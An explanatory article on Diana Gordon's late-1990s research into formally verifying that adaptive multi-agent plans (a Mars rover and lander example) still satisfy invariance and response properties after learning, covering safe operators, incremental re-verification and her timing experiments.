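# Diana Gordon's "Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers" and early work on verifiable learning agents

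## The problem: an agent that changes after it has been checked

Diana Gordon's *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998) is about agents that keep learning after their designers have put them to work. An agent here is a program or robot that acts for long stretches without a person steering it. Designers can test an agent, or even prove things about it, before they release it. But if it then learns, it is no longer quite the agent they checked. Gordon looked for ways to let an agent learn in the field and still guarantee that it follows certain fixed rules. The paper is on pages 224 to 232 of the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Her much longer *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2000, explains the problem from the beginning.

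Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, did this work at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. She was in its artificial intelligence center from June 1986 to June 2001, according to her curriculum vitae (Spears, 2009). In 1990 she received a doctorate from the University of Maryland with a thesis on inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learning program prefer one generalization to another when both fit the data. Much of her early work was on that subject, but ML Anthology's page *Gordon, Diana F.* also lists two papers, from 1990 and 1991, on reactive plans, which tell an agent how to respond to whatever situation it is in instead of fixing a sequence of steps beforehand. The first, written with John Grefenstette, was about explaining plans learned from experience. It is hard to vouch for a plan that no person wrote, so this work seems closely related to verification.

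The 1998 title is presumably a joke, since it names three kinds of science fiction machine that are not obvious candidates for good behavior. The Borg, from *Star Trek*, are cyborgs that share one mind and absorb other species into it by force. Bolos are self-aware tanks in stories that Keith Laumer began in 1960. Their builders fit them with safeguards, including a program that wipes a tank's mind if it refuses an authorized order. In one story, the program kills a Bolo that had refused to obey a traitor. Berserkers are Fred Saberhagen's life-hating machines, mostly enormous spaceships. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berserkers* traces them to a January 1963 story.

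### Adaptive, predictable and timely

Gordon wants an agent to be adaptive, predictable and timely, but these goals conflict. A designer cannot foresee everything an agent will meet, so the agent must be able to change its own plan. Learning makes its behavior harder to predict, though. Members of the project behind Soar, an architecture for building AI systems, told Gordon that even chunking, Soar's simple learning mechanism, can substantially reduce a system's predictability. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system obeys a rule, can restore predictability. But verification is slow, and an agent in the middle of a task may not have time for it.

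Checking an agent once before release is not enough, because the proof no longer applies once the agent changes the plan that was checked. Checking from scratch after every change would restore the guarantee, and may be fine for a single agent with a small plan. But the computation needed for a check grows exponentially with the number of agents. By the time of Gordon's paper, researchers had verified a system with 10<sup>120</sup> states, using techniques that shrink the search. Gordon objects that many of these techniques apply only in restricted cases, few are fully automatic, and none suits a system that learning has just altered.

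Most of the applications Gordon describes are future possibilities. Antivirus programs might evolve better ways of fighting viruses, but someone would have to make sure that they don't evolve virus-like behavior themselves. Data-mining agents might adapt to changing computing environments while staying within the limits of a secure or proprietary system. Planetary rovers would have to cope with unforeseen conditions while staying within critical mission parameters, and automated factories would have to cope with broken equipment while staying within essential tolerances. Gordon also mentions discussions at the Universities Space Research Association about unmanned orbiting vehicles that would run partly automated experiments.

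The last example, or something like it, really happened. Citing the *New York Times* of September 21, 1991, Gordon recounts that New York's electric utilities could not meet demand, and that the telephone company AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the local power grid. According to this account, the move caused a power overload. AT&T lost its own power and its regional network broke down. The breakdown spread to communications nationally and to air traffic control, and air travel shut down across the country. Gordon calls AT&T's move a manual adaptation, and expects software agents to make more and more such moves in future.

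Other accounts differ on most links in this chain of events. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*, AT&T was making a routine switch to its own power supply because warm weather had strained the public one. Its backup diesel generators failed to start because of a faulty rectifier. The switching office fell back on a battery with about six hours' reserve, and the operators missed the alarms until the battery was nearly drained. This version includes no overload caused by AT&T's generators. GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the loss of most long-distance service to and from New York City, with 1,174 flights canceled or delayed and 85,000 passengers inconvenienced. The outage was serious and its effects reached well beyond New York, but it did not shut down communications nationwide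 or halt all air travel.

AT&T told the FCC that the outage happened because staff had not followed existing procedures, as the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future* reported. If so, a proof that the procedures were sound would not have prevented it. For Gordon's argument, the episode illustrates how far a local failure can spread, but it is weak evidence that unverified adaptation causes such failures.

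### From Asimov's First Law to a rule one can test

The word "Asimovian" refers to Isaac Asimov, whose science fiction of the 1940s gave robots three laws. The first is that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington had already taken this up as a technical problem in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). They imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole as told but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway, and a "softbot", or software robot, that frees disk space as told by deleting irreplaceable files without a backup. In the paper, subtitled "A Call to Arms", they argue that people need a believable and computationally tractable way of making autonomous agents obey the First Law before releasing them into the world.

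Weld and Etzioni's proposal used classical planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A user could declare a condition *dont-disturb*, and the planner would then test each action before adding it to the plan. If an action threatened the condition, the planner had to avoid the damage, for example by first copying a file to tape, or reject the action, even if that meant refusing the user's order. A weaker constraint, *restore*, only required the agent to clean up afterwards, and the user's orders overrode it. The scheme assumed that the agent had complete and correct knowledge of the starting situation, that nothing else changed the world, and that the effects of actions were fully predictable. Weld and Etzioni also considered having an agent prove in a general temporal logic, a logic of statements about time, that an action was harmless before taking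 it, but they set this aside as computationally intractable.

Gordon answers the call, focusing on agents that learn. She argues that the First Law is too general to implement directly, so someone must first translate it into specific rules that can be tested on a system, such as "Never delete a user's file." How much of the law these rules preserve is a separate problem. Gordon calls such rules properties, and she defines an Asimovian agent as one that can verify reasonably efficiently whether the properties its users have set still hold after it has adapted. She does use temporal logic, which is workable here because she checks only whether a finite plan ever permits a certain pattern of actions, rather than whether an action is harmless in the world at large.

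### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's running example is a planetary mission like Pathfinder, which put a lander and a rover on Mars, except that Gordon's mission has two rovers. The far rover, F, collects samples and data at a distance. The intermediary rover, I, carries them from F to the lander, L, which transmits data to Earth. The three agents' plans are deliberately simple.

Each plan is a finite-state automaton, a finite set of states with arrows between them, where each state stands for a subtask. F is either COLLECTING or DELIVERING, I is either RECEIVING or DELIVERING, and L is TRANSMITTING, PAUSING or RECEIVING. For each state, the plan lists the actions the agent may take. In COLLECTING, F may choose F-collect or F-deliver, but in DELIVERING it can only choose F-deliver. The plan doesn't specify how the agent chooses (perhaps from a sensor reading), so anything proved about the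 plan holds whichever allowed action the agent takes.

Each arrow has a transition condition, which is a logical expression about what the agents have just done. At every time step, each agent picks an action, observes the actions of any other agents that its plan mentions, and follows the arrow whose condition is satisfied. For example, F stays in COLLECTING if it collects while I delivers, written F-collect ∧ I-deliver, where ∧ means "and". After any other combination, it moves to DELIVERING. Gordon requires plans to be complete and deterministic, meaning that from each state, every possible combination of actions satisfies the condition on exactly one arrow.

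For verification, a plan is the set of all action sequences that an agent could produce by starting in one of the plan's initial states and following the arrows. Each sequence is infinite because these agents have no built-in finishing point.

Answering any question about the three agents together requires building their product plan. Its states are the combinations of the individual states, here 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, and the condition for moving from one combination to another is all the individual conditions joined by "and". The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with three states each would have 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049. The table follows one of Gordon's sample runs through the product plan.

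| Step | Joint state (F, I, L) | Joint action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING | F-collect, I-receive, L-transmit |
| 2 | DELIVERING, RECEIVING, RECEIVING | F-deliver, I-receive, L-receive |
| 3 | DELIVERING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING | F-deliver, I-receive, L-transmit |
| 4 | DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING | F-deliver, I-deliver, L-receive |
| 5 | COLLECTING, RECEIVING, RECEIVING | and so on |

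A plan S satisfies a property P, written S ⊨ P, if every action sequence that S allows obeys P. Gordon concentrates on two kinds of property. An invariance property excludes some action, or combination of actions, for good. Her example, P1, is that I never delivers while L transmits, since the lander might otherwise run into trouble taking in new data while sending older data to Earth:

P1 = □ ¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

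The box is temporal logic's "always", and ¬ means "not". A response property says that whenever a trigger action happens, a response action eventually follows. Her example, P2, is that after F delivers, L eventually receives:

P2 = □ (F-deliver → ◇ L-receive)

The arrow means "implies" and the diamond means "eventually", in the sense of some finite but unspecified time. P2 sets L no deadline.

(One could also enforce a ban on an action by blocking it at run time. Gordon's objection is that nobody would then know whether the plan, with that action missing, is still any good at its task.)

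In the run above, I delivers only in step 4, when L is receiving, and F's deliveries in steps 2 and 3 are both followed by a step in which L receives. But four steps of one run don't show what happens in every run, and neither does reading the plans individually. L's plan and I's plan each have an arrow for the case in which L transmits while I delivers, which P1 forbids, and I's arrow keeps I in DELIVERING. P1 can hold only if no joint run ever reaches that case, and Gordon remarks that most readers would find this difficult or impossible to determine by looking at the diagrams.

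Model checking determines it by brute force, searching every state that the agents can reach from an initial state. For an invariance property, the checker looks at each joint action available along the way and fails the plan if it finds a forbidden one. Response properties need more care, because no finite stretch of behavior can violate P2: L might always receive later. A violation has to be an infinite sequence, and in a plan with finitely many states an infinite sequence must sooner or later go around in a cycle. So the checker takes a second automaton, one that accepts the sequences that violate the property, and forms its product with the plan. It then looks for a reachable cycle through one of the states that the second automaton marks as bad. If there is such a cycle, the agents could go around it forever, F having delivered and L never receiving. (Gordon's automaton follows only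 the first trigger in each sequence, which in all her experiments was equivalent to checking the full property.)

The check either confirms that a plan satisfies a property or produces a counterexample. Gordon's checker found that the product plan for F, I and L satisfies both P1 and P2.

### Checking inside a loop

Suppose the lander learns, and changes one condition in its plan. Previously, if L transmitted while I was receiving, L moved from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING. Now it stays in TRANSMITTING. In step 3 of the table, F delivers, I receives and L transmits. I then moves to DELIVERING as before, but L is still in TRANSMITTING. On the next step I can only deliver, and L may transmit. That breaks P1, even though I's plan is the same as before and L's new plan looks harmless on its own, since the lander just goes on sending for longer.

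Gordon therefore puts verification inside a loop. A designer writes the initial plans, or an evolutionary algorithm evolves them in simulation by making small changes to candidate plans and keeping the fitter ones. Before release, someone verifies the product plan and repairs whatever fails. Once at work, an agent applies a learning operator when circumstances call for it. Each operator makes one elementary change to the agent's plan, such as deleting an arrow or widening the condition on it. Agents with separate plans take turns making these changes. The agent with the most computing power, the lander in this example, rebuilds the product plan where necessary and verifies it again. If a property fails, the counterexample guides the choice of a different change or a repair, and the cycle continues for as long as the agents run. Gordon leaves the method of repair to future research.

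Gordon concentrates on the second check because the agents must do it in the field, perhaps with very little time. They can sometimes skip it. For example, if damage disables the lander's transmitter, L can delete L-transmit from the actions it may take, and Gordon shows that this kind of deletion needs no new verification. She traces the idea of changes that provably preserve properties to her 1998 ICML paper, which also contains results for agents with finite lifetimes. For changes without such a proof, the 2000 article adds algorithms that recheck only what the change could have affected.

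## Changes to a plan that are proved safe in advance

The fastest check is one that the agents can skip. Gordon calls a learning operator safe for a property P if it never turns a plan that satisfies P into one that doesn't. If the operator changes plan S into plan S', this means that

S ⊨ P implies S' ⊨ P

whatever plan S the operator starts from. (Gordon's abbreviation is SML, for "safe machine learning method".) Someone proves this once, on paper, and the result then covers plans of any size, so it costs the agents no time in the field. But the promise is conditional. If the original plan broke the rule, the changed plan may break it too, so the designers still need the full check before release.

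Gordon says that *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers*, where this idea first appeared, also covers learning that changes the vocabulary of a plan. The conditions in a plan are expressions that combine the basic actions using "and", "or" and "not", and all such expressions form a Boolean algebra. Learning can change that algebra, for example through abstraction, which generally means replacing detailed descriptions with coarser ones.

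The 2000 article keeps the vocabulary fixed and changes only the arrows and their conditions. It has no operators for adding or deleting states. Properties are about actions, and a state affects the possible actions only through the arrows into and out of it.

Gordon cites a partial precedent, a 1994 method by Goldman and Rosenschein that changes agents' automata in ways that ensure coordination. In that method, a plan developer edits the automata by hand. Gordon wanted operators that an agent could apply by itself.

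### The operators

The condition on an arrow can be thought of as a set of joint actions. In the lander's plan, for instance, I-receive ∧ L-transmit covers two joint actions, because F may be either collecting or delivering. Gordon builds every change from four primitive operators. In the table, M is an arrow's existing condition, z is the set of actions that learning removes or adds, and 0 is the empty condition, equivalent to having no arrow.

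| Operator | Condition before | Condition after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | M | 0 |
| Specialize | M | M ∧ ¬z, which still covers something |
| Add | 0 | z |
| Generalize | M | M ∨ z, where M covered none of z before |

A primitive operator that deletes an arrow can leave a plan incomplete. One that generalizes an arrow can make the plan nondeterministic, if the arrow then covers an action that another arrow from the same state already covers. Gordon requires the learner to prevent both problems, and defines some larger operators that prevent them automatically.

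One of these changes removes an action from those an agent may take in a given state. This may require changing several arrows at once. If F can no longer choose F-collect in COLLECTING, the arrow from COLLECTING back to itself disappears, because F followed it only after collecting. The arrow to DELIVERING now covers only F-deliver.

Other operators move actions from one arrow to another out of the same state. They delete or specialize the old arrow, then add or generalize the new one. Suppose an agent goes from state 1 to state 2 on action a or b, and from state 1 to state 3 on action c. Moving both a and b to the second arrow is "delete and generalize": the arrow to state 2 is deleted, and the agent now goes to state 3 on a, b or c. Moving only b is "specialize and generalize". Moving b onto a newly created arrow from state 1 back to itself is "specialize and add". Moving c onto such a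 new arrow is "delete and add", because c was the only action on the old arrow.

Gordon gives the separate name "stay" to any move whose new arrow leads back to the state it started from, whether or not that arrow existed before. It fits the common case where an agent should no longer go somewhere and might as well remain where it is. For example, if rover I got stuck at the lander and couldn't meet F for an unknown time, it could switch to a temporary plan in which it starts in DELIVERING and stays there whatever the others do.

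### Why cutting a plan back is safe

Suppose learning deletes an arrow from S, or narrows the condition on one, and the result is S'. Take any action sequence that S' allows. By definition, there is a path through S', starting in an initial state, on which every action satisfies the condition on the arrow at that step. All those arrows are also in S, with conditions at least as broad. So the same path exists in S, and S allows the sequence too. If L(S) is the set of all sequences that S allows, then

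L(S') ⊆ L(S).

Suppose that S satisfies P. Then every sequence in L(S) obeys P, so every sequence in its subset L(S') does too, and S' satisfies P. Gordon states this result as two theorems, one for whole arrows and one for conditions, with the safety of deleting and specializing as corollaries.

The argument works for any property P that each sequence either obeys or breaks by itself, including invariance and response properties. It does not cover rules about which sequences must remain available, such as "wherever the rover is, it could still get back to the lander", because deleting an arrow can easily break them. Gordon's properties are not of this kind, since they are written in linear temporal logic, whose formulas apply to one future at a time and cannot express such rules.

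The result holds for response properties even when learning deletes an arrow between a trigger and its response. Gordon raises the worry that the trigger could then occur without a response, and answers that the deletion only removes sequences. Those that relied on the missing arrow are gone, including their triggers, and any that remain were in the original plan, where every trigger had its response.

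Adding or generalizing instead gives L(S) ⊆ L(S'), and the old check did not cover the new sequences. Adding an arrow breaks an invariance property if the agent can reach the arrow and its condition is the forbidden action. Generalizing can also break one. Suppose an agent discovers a new action d and widens a condition from c to c ∨ d. If the agent can reach that arrow, d can now happen, and the plan breaks any rule that bans d. Many additions are harmless, but the type of operator alone is not enough to tell which.

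### Moving actions without reaching anything new

Every move includes a risky step, because it ends by adding or generalizing. The whole move may still be safe, because the actions it puts on the new arrow were just taken off the old one.

For invariance properties, safety depends on whether the agent can reach a forbidden action. Gordon's accessibility condition requires that, before learning, the agent could already reach the new arrow's destination whenever it could reach the state where the two arrows start. "Delete and generalize" and "specialize and generalize" meet this condition because the new arrow already existed, so the agent could have followed it. "Stay" meets it because the destination is the state where the agent already is.

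These moves can be proved safe because every action that can happen after learning could already happen before. The moved actions were already available in the state where both arrows start. If the agent could reach that state, the original check covered those actions, and otherwise the state remains unreachable. The move doesn't make the destination newly reachable either, so it opens up no new states or actions further on. Therefore, if the original plan allowed no forbidden actions, these moves can't introduce any.

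"Delete and add" and "specialize and add" have no such guarantee when the new arrow goes to a different state. That state may have been unreachable before, so the plan could have included a forbidden action there without violating any property. The new arrow would let the agent reach that action. Gordon's third theorem is that an operator is guaranteed to preserve every invariance property if and only if it cannot make any new state or action reachable.

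This safety guarantee is weaker than the one for deletion. A move that meets the accessibility condition can still create new sequences, but only of old actions. These sequences don't affect invariance properties, because those properties don't depend on the order of actions. Gordon still considers the result significant because many important applications require testing only invariance properties.

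### A trigger that never gets its response

Response properties do depend on order. Gordon's counterexample uses the property

P3 = □ (a → ◇ d)

so every a must eventually lead to a d. The agent reaches state 2 by doing b. In state 2 it can do e, which keeps it there, or a, which takes it to state 3. The plan satisfies P3, so once the agent has done a and moved to state 3, a d must follow sooner or later.

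Learning now applies "stay". It deletes the arrow from state 2 to state 3 and moves a onto the arrow from state 2 back to itself, whose condition becomes e ∨ a. The agent can do b, then a, and find itself still in state 2, where it can do a again. The changed plan therefore allows

b, a, a, a, …

without end. There is no d anywhere in this sequence, so P3 fails. Any invariance property that held before still holds, because a and b were both possible already.

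A response property can fail even if the changed plan still allows the agent to satisfy it. In Gordon's variation, the arrow to state 3 originally has the condition f ∨ a, and learning moves only the a to another arrow. The agent can still reach state 3 by doing f, but the plan doesn't require it to, so the sequence b, a, a, a, … remains possible. This variation specializes one arrow and generalizes another, so it shows that "specialize and generalize" can break response properties, as the original example shows for "delete and generalize".

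Gordon's fourth theorem generalizes from this. No operator that can introduce a new sequence with an endlessly repeating part is guaranteed to preserve response properties. All the moves can do this, for instance by widening a condition on a cycle. In fact, any operator here that can add a sequence can add one that ends in endless repetition. This follows from a standard result in automata theory: if one finite automaton of this kind allows infinite sequences that another does not, at least one of those sequences ends in endless repetition. So only deleting and specializing keep a guarantee, because they never add a sequence.

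### When each agent has its own plan

Everything so far assumes that learning changes the verified plan itself. This is true for an agent working alone and for a team that shares one joint plan, where the most powerful agent makes the change and sends everyone a copy. If each agent instead learns on its own plan, the properties that matter are still those of the product plan, and a change to one agent's plan may become a different kind of change in the product plan.

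Deleting and specializing remain safe. The condition on an arrow in the product plan joins the agents' individual conditions with "and", so narrowing one of them can only narrow the joint condition or make it impossible to satisfy. The set of joint sequences shrinks, as before. Gordon points out that the agents don't need to build the product plan after such a change, however many of them are learning.

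Generalizing a condition in one agent's plan, however, can add an arrow to the product plan. Suppose one agent moves from state 1 to state 2 on d, while a second agent stays in its own state on b but not on d. No joint action satisfies both conditions, so the product plan has no arrow for this combination. If the first agent generalizes its condition to d ∨ b, both agents' conditions cover b, and the product plan gains an arrow, which may lead to a joint state that was previously unreachable. "Delete and generalize" and "specialize and generalize" are therefore no longer guaranteed to preserve invariance properties.

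"Stay" loses its guarantee as well, and Gordon uses the lander to show why. As in the earlier example, L moves the condition I-receive ∧ L-transmit from its arrow to RECEIVING onto the arrow that keeps it in TRANSMITTING. This meets the accessibility condition in L's own plan. But the product plan starts with F in COLLECTING, I in RECEIVING and L in TRANSMITTING. If F delivers, I receives and L transmits, the three used to end up in DELIVERING, DELIVERING and RECEIVING, but now they end up in DELIVERING, DELIVERING and TRANSMITTING. The rovers have moved while the lander has stayed, which puts the three in a joint state they could not reach before.

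Gordon's account ends at the new joint state. It follows from the three plans that P1 fails there, as in the earlier example, because on the next step agent I can only deliver and L may transmit. They can repeat these actions indefinitely, since I stays in DELIVERING as long as L transmits, and L stays in TRANSMITTING as long as I delivers. This breaks P2 too, because F delivered in the first step and L may never receive.

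The plans also imply a similar problem for the stuck rover. If I stays in DELIVERING whatever happens, P1 is safe only if L is in RECEIVING when the temporary plan starts, because L then remains there. If L is in TRANSMITTING, it may transmit at once while I delivers. If L is in PAUSING, it moves to TRANSMITTING after one step and may then do the same. Under the old plan, I would have left DELIVERING after that pause. Gordon offers the temporary plan only to illustrate "stay" and doesn't suggest that it preserves P1, but the example shows that a harmful change can look natural when only one agent's plan is considered.

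This table summarizes Gordon's results. "No guarantee" means that the operator breaks the property in some cases, not in all.

| Operator | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Either, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, specialize, remove an allowed action | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Delete and generalize, specialize and generalize, stay | Safe | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Delete and add, specialize and add (unless also a stay) | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
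| Add, generalize, allow a new action | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

### Safe but useless plans

A plan that allows no sequences satisfies every property, because it has no sequence that could violate one. Repeated deletion leads toward such a plan, and each deletion counts as safe.

The rovers can get stuck after one step. Suppose that F's delivery mechanism fails and F deletes F-deliver, just as the lander could delete L-transmit. F starts in COLLECTING, and I starts in RECEIVING, where it can only receive. F collects and, because I is not delivering, moves to DELIVERING. Its only action there was F-deliver, so it now has no next step. The product plan then has no infinite sequences, so P1 and P2 hold trivially. Checking F's plan alone would not reveal the problem, because F could collect forever if I were always delivering.

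A dead end can also make the proof misleading when the rest of the plan still works. Suppose an agent takes a trigger action that leads to a state from which learning has removed every action. The agent freezes and the response never occurs. The response property still formally holds, because the proof covers only infinite sequences and this one is finite.

Gordon replies that the learner has to check that it has not produced a useless plan, meaning one with no sequences. Gordon gives no method for this, saying only that efficient ones were under development. The learner would avoid both problems above if it never removed the last allowed action from a state and kept every plan complete. Each agent would then always have an action to take and a next state to move to, so the joint plan could not run out of sequences. The lander still meets these conditions when it loses L-transmit, because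 it can pause in TRANSMITTING.

A plan can satisfy P1 and P2, and not be empty, yet still be useless. Gordon's example of removing an action is to stop allowing F-collect in COLLECTING. The resulting plan still satisfies both properties, but F can only deliver, in either state and for as long as it runs, so it never collects anything to deliver. Gordon's objection to blocking forbidden actions at run time applies here too. In evolutionary learning, the fitness function scores how well a plan meets the agent's goals, which the safety proofs do not assess.

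## Checking again quickly when no proof is available

An agent that only deletes or narrows arrows never has to check its plan again, but an agent that adds something usually does. *Re-verification of Adaptive Agents' Plans*, a 1999 technical report from the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence, followed Gordon's 1998 paper. Like that paper, it has results for agents with finite lifetimes, and it also includes experiments on sparse plans, whose states allow relatively few actions. In the 2000 article, Gordon mainly aims to speed up reverification for agents that run indefinitely, and she reports timings on dense plans.

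The closest earlier method for rechecking a system without starting over comes from Oleg Sokolsky and Scott Smolka's *Incremental Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus* (1994). It rechecks software after a user edits it, treating each edit as adding or deleting arrows in a structure much like Gordon's automata. Gordon describes its measured results as good but points out that it assumes a single automaton, so it does not cover a team in which one agent changes its own plan and thereby alters what the whole team can do.

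### Why checking from scratch is slow

Gordon's programs store a plan as a table, with a row for each state and a column for each joint action. Each entry gives the next state, or 0 if the action is not possible in that state. The lander's table has 3 rows and 12 columns, since the three agents have 2 × 2 × 3 joint actions. The product plan's table has 12 rows and 12 columns, so it has 144 entries.

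These tables grow quickly. Three agents with 45 states each and 12 joint actions have a product table with 45<sup>3</sup> × 12 = 1,093,500 entries. A fourth agent of the same size would multiply that by 45, even if the number of joint actions stayed the same. To fill in each entry, the program must look up what every agent's plan does.

Then comes the check itself. For an invariance property, the program visits each reachable entry once at most. A response property can take far longer. Gordon uses a standard algorithm, also found in the model checker Spin, that searches the product of the plan and the automaton for violations. Whenever this search arrives at a bad state, it starts a second, nested search for a path leading back to that state. In the worst case, the work is proportional to

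(|B| + 1) × (number of joint states) × |P| × (number of joint actions),

where |B| is the number of bad states in the product and |P| is the number of states in the property's automaton. With thousands of bad states, the program may go through much of the table thousands of times.

### Updating the table and restarting the search

Gordon's general incremental methods assume that learning changes one entry in one table. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, L stays in TRANSMITTING instead of moving to RECEIVING, but only for the joint action in which F delivers, I receives and L transmits. In the product table, this change can affect only the entries for that joint action in the four joint states where L is TRANSMITTING. Gordon's program recomputes those 4 entries instead of all 144. With three 45-state plans, it would recompute 2,025 entries instead of 1,093,500.

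The search can also start where learning changed the plan. During the previous check, the program marked every joint state it visited. It now starts from the marked states that contain the changed agent's state, and its first step follows only the changed action. After that, it searches as a full check would.

The lander example has two such starting points, both with I in RECEIVING. One is the joint state COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING. From there, the changed action leads to DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING, so the program finds the violation of P1 after one move.

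For invariance properties, the program can keep most of its marks from the previous check. If the changed action leads to a state which that check visited, the check already covered everything beyond it, and the search can stop. For response properties, the program has to clear the marks and search those states again. Part of the plan may have passed the previous check only because no trigger came before it, and the changed action may now lead there from a trigger.

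None of this improves the check's worst case, because a single change can still affect almost every joint state. Sokolsky and Smolka's method has the same limitation. The savings therefore depend on the plans agents have and the changes they make.

### Two tests that need no search

If learning only generalizes an existing arrow, the agents can avoid searching altogether. They could already follow the arrow, so no state becomes newly reachable, and only the actions added to the arrow's condition are new. Gordon's tests for this case therefore use only the old condition, y, and the added actions, z. The tests work for a single agent or for a team that shares one joint plan, but not for agents that learn on separate plans, because generalizing can then add an arrow to the product plan.

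For an invariance property, a change passes if the previous check never reached the state where the arrow starts, or if z contains no forbidden action. For example, if the rule bans e and learning widens a reachable arrow's condition from a to a ∨ c, the program only needs to check that c is not e.

The test for a response property is stricter. It rejects a change if z contains a trigger, or if every action in y is a response but some action in z is not. Otherwise, the change passes. Gordon reasons that if the agents could already follow the arrow without giving a response, the property cannot have depended on a response at that step. If every old action was a response, the property may have depended on it, so the new actions must be responses too.

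A change to the rovers' joint plan shows how the two tests can disagree. In the joint state COLLECTING, RECEIVING, RECEIVING, L can only receive. Suppose learning also lets L pause there when F collects and I receives, and the agents then follow the same arrow as if L had received. The added action is

F-collect ∧ I-receive ∧ L-pause.

P1 forbids only actions that combine I-deliver with L-transmit. The added action does not combine them, so the change passes the invariance test. In P2, F-deliver is the trigger and L-receive is the response. The added action is not a trigger, but it lacks L-receive, which every old action on this arrow includes, so the change fails the response test.

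Tracing the three plans shows that the change would have been harmless, because P2 would still hold. Except at the start of a run, the agents reach this joint state only right after L has received, so no delivery is waiting for a response. After the pause, F moves to DELIVERING, and L has to receive within three steps whatever the agents choose.

The test cannot detect this because it does not check what comes before or after the arrow. In other plans, the same kind of rejection is correct. In Gordon's example, *a* is the trigger, *d* is the response, and the plan allows the sequence *a*, *b*, *b*, *d*. If learning lets *c* replace that *d*, and no *d* comes later, the trigger never gets its response.

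### Soundness and false errors

Gordon calls a checking method sound if the plan satisfies the property whenever the method reports success, and complete if the plan violates the property whenever the method reports failure. All the incremental methods are sound for the properties they cover, provided the plan satisfied the property before learning. But some are not complete, so they can produce false errors, as in the pause example.

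| Method | Changes it covers | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted search, invariance | Any change to one entry | Yes | Yes |
| Restarted search, response | Any change to one entry | Yes | No |
| Invariance test | Generalizing an arrow in a single or joint plan | Yes | Yes |
| Response test | Generalizing an arrow in a single or joint plan, alone or as part of a move | Yes | No |

The restarted search can report false errors for response properties because Gordon's automaton checks only the first trigger in each sequence, and a search that starts partway through a plan may be unable to determine whether the trigger it finds is the first. In Gordon's setting, such an error would still be a violation of the full response property, so this kind of incompleteness is useful.

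The restarted search is guaranteed to be sound for properties about what happens later, such as "every p is followed by q", and for properties that don't depend on order, but the guarantee doesn't cover "every p is preceded by q".

When the response test rejects a change, the agent cannot tell what to repair, or even whether anything is wrong, so it has to try another change. As an alternative, Gordon suggests running the general search whenever the quick test rejects a change. This would remove the quick test's false errors and allow learning to add triggers, but the agent would save time only on changes that pass.

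### The timing experiments

Gordon wrote the programs in C and timed them on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. Each run used three agents with random plans of 25 or 45 states each, and the same 12 joint actions. Gordon used five invariance properties and five response properties, and ran each with six random seeds, so every average covers 30 runs. She gave the methods under comparison the same plans and the same changes.

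The plans had to satisfy the properties before learning began, so Gordon blocked every forbidden action for the invariance properties and every trigger for the response properties. The response experiments therefore started with plans in which no trigger could occur. The 1999 report also covers sparse plans with 65 states, but dense plans of that size would have taken too much computer time.

In the first experiment, learning changed one random entry in one agent's plan, and the program then updated the product plan. In the second, learning generalized an arrow in the joint plan by adding one action. The table gives average times for plans with 45 states.

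| Task | Incremental, seconds | From scratch, seconds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the product plan for an invariance check | 0.000492 | 0.192774 | About 390 times |
| Check invariance after changing one entry | 0.000528 | 0.211851 | About 400 times |
| Check response after changing one entry | 0.090824 | 0.183409 | About 2 times |
| Test invariance after generalizing | 0.000002 | 0.205082 | About 100,000 times |
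| Test response after generalizing | 0.000006 | 2,870.784934 | About 480 million times |

The first result is close to what one would expect, since the incremental method recomputes 540 times fewer entries. The two response checks after a single changed entry differ much less, because the restarted search still has to revisit old states. No violations occurred in the first experiment, so its timings describe only successful checks, although Gordon had seen this kind of change cause violations on other occasions.

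Some of Gordon's printed totals for updating and checking do not equal the sum of their parts. For invariance properties and 25-state plans, building the product from scratch took 0.031594 seconds and checking it took 0.024877. The sum is 0.056471, but the printed total is 0.340817, apparently because someone misplaced a decimal point in the first number. For 45-state plans, two of the printed totals seem to count the product step twice.

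These slips reverse the comparison between plan sizes. In the printed totals, the full incremental procedure for invariance properties is about 900 times faster than starting from scratch with 25 states, but only about 230 times faster with 45. The separate times give a speedup that grows with plan size, from about 150 times with 25 states to about 350 times with 45.

Gordon also implemented the rover example with agents that learn on separate plans, and reports significant speedups there, but gives no times.

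### The half-billion-fold speedup

Gordon's most striking claim, a half-billion-fold speedup, comes from the last row of the table. Dividing 2,871 seconds by 0.000006 seconds gives about 480 million. The exact ratio is uncertain because the smaller time has only one significant digit. A much more important question is why the full check took 48 minutes on average.

A full response check took 0.18 seconds in the first experiment, where there were no errors. In the second, it found an average of 12,553 errors per run, each requiring a nested search, and took about 0.23 seconds per error. So most of the time in the second experiment was probably spent finding every error, whereas the quick test only accepts or rejects the change.

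An agent deciding whether to accept a change could stop checking at the first error. Gordon designed the full algorithm to do this efficiently, but did not time it that way in the experiment. Building the product took 0.70 seconds. If finding the first error then took a few tenths of a second, the whole check would take about a second, and the quick test would be somewhat over 100,000 times faster. This is a rough estimate, since some nested searches might find nothing before the first error turned up. The speedup would still be very large, but several thousand times smaller than the one Gordon reports.

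The quick test was also often wrong. Gordon counts 33% of its predictions as false errors for 25-state plans and 50% for 45-state plans. At both sizes, the test rejected an average of 0.73 changes per run, or 22 of the 30. If the percentages refer to all 30 predictions, as seems likely, then at the larger size 15 of the 22 rejections were mistaken, and the test accepted only 8 of 23 harmless changes.

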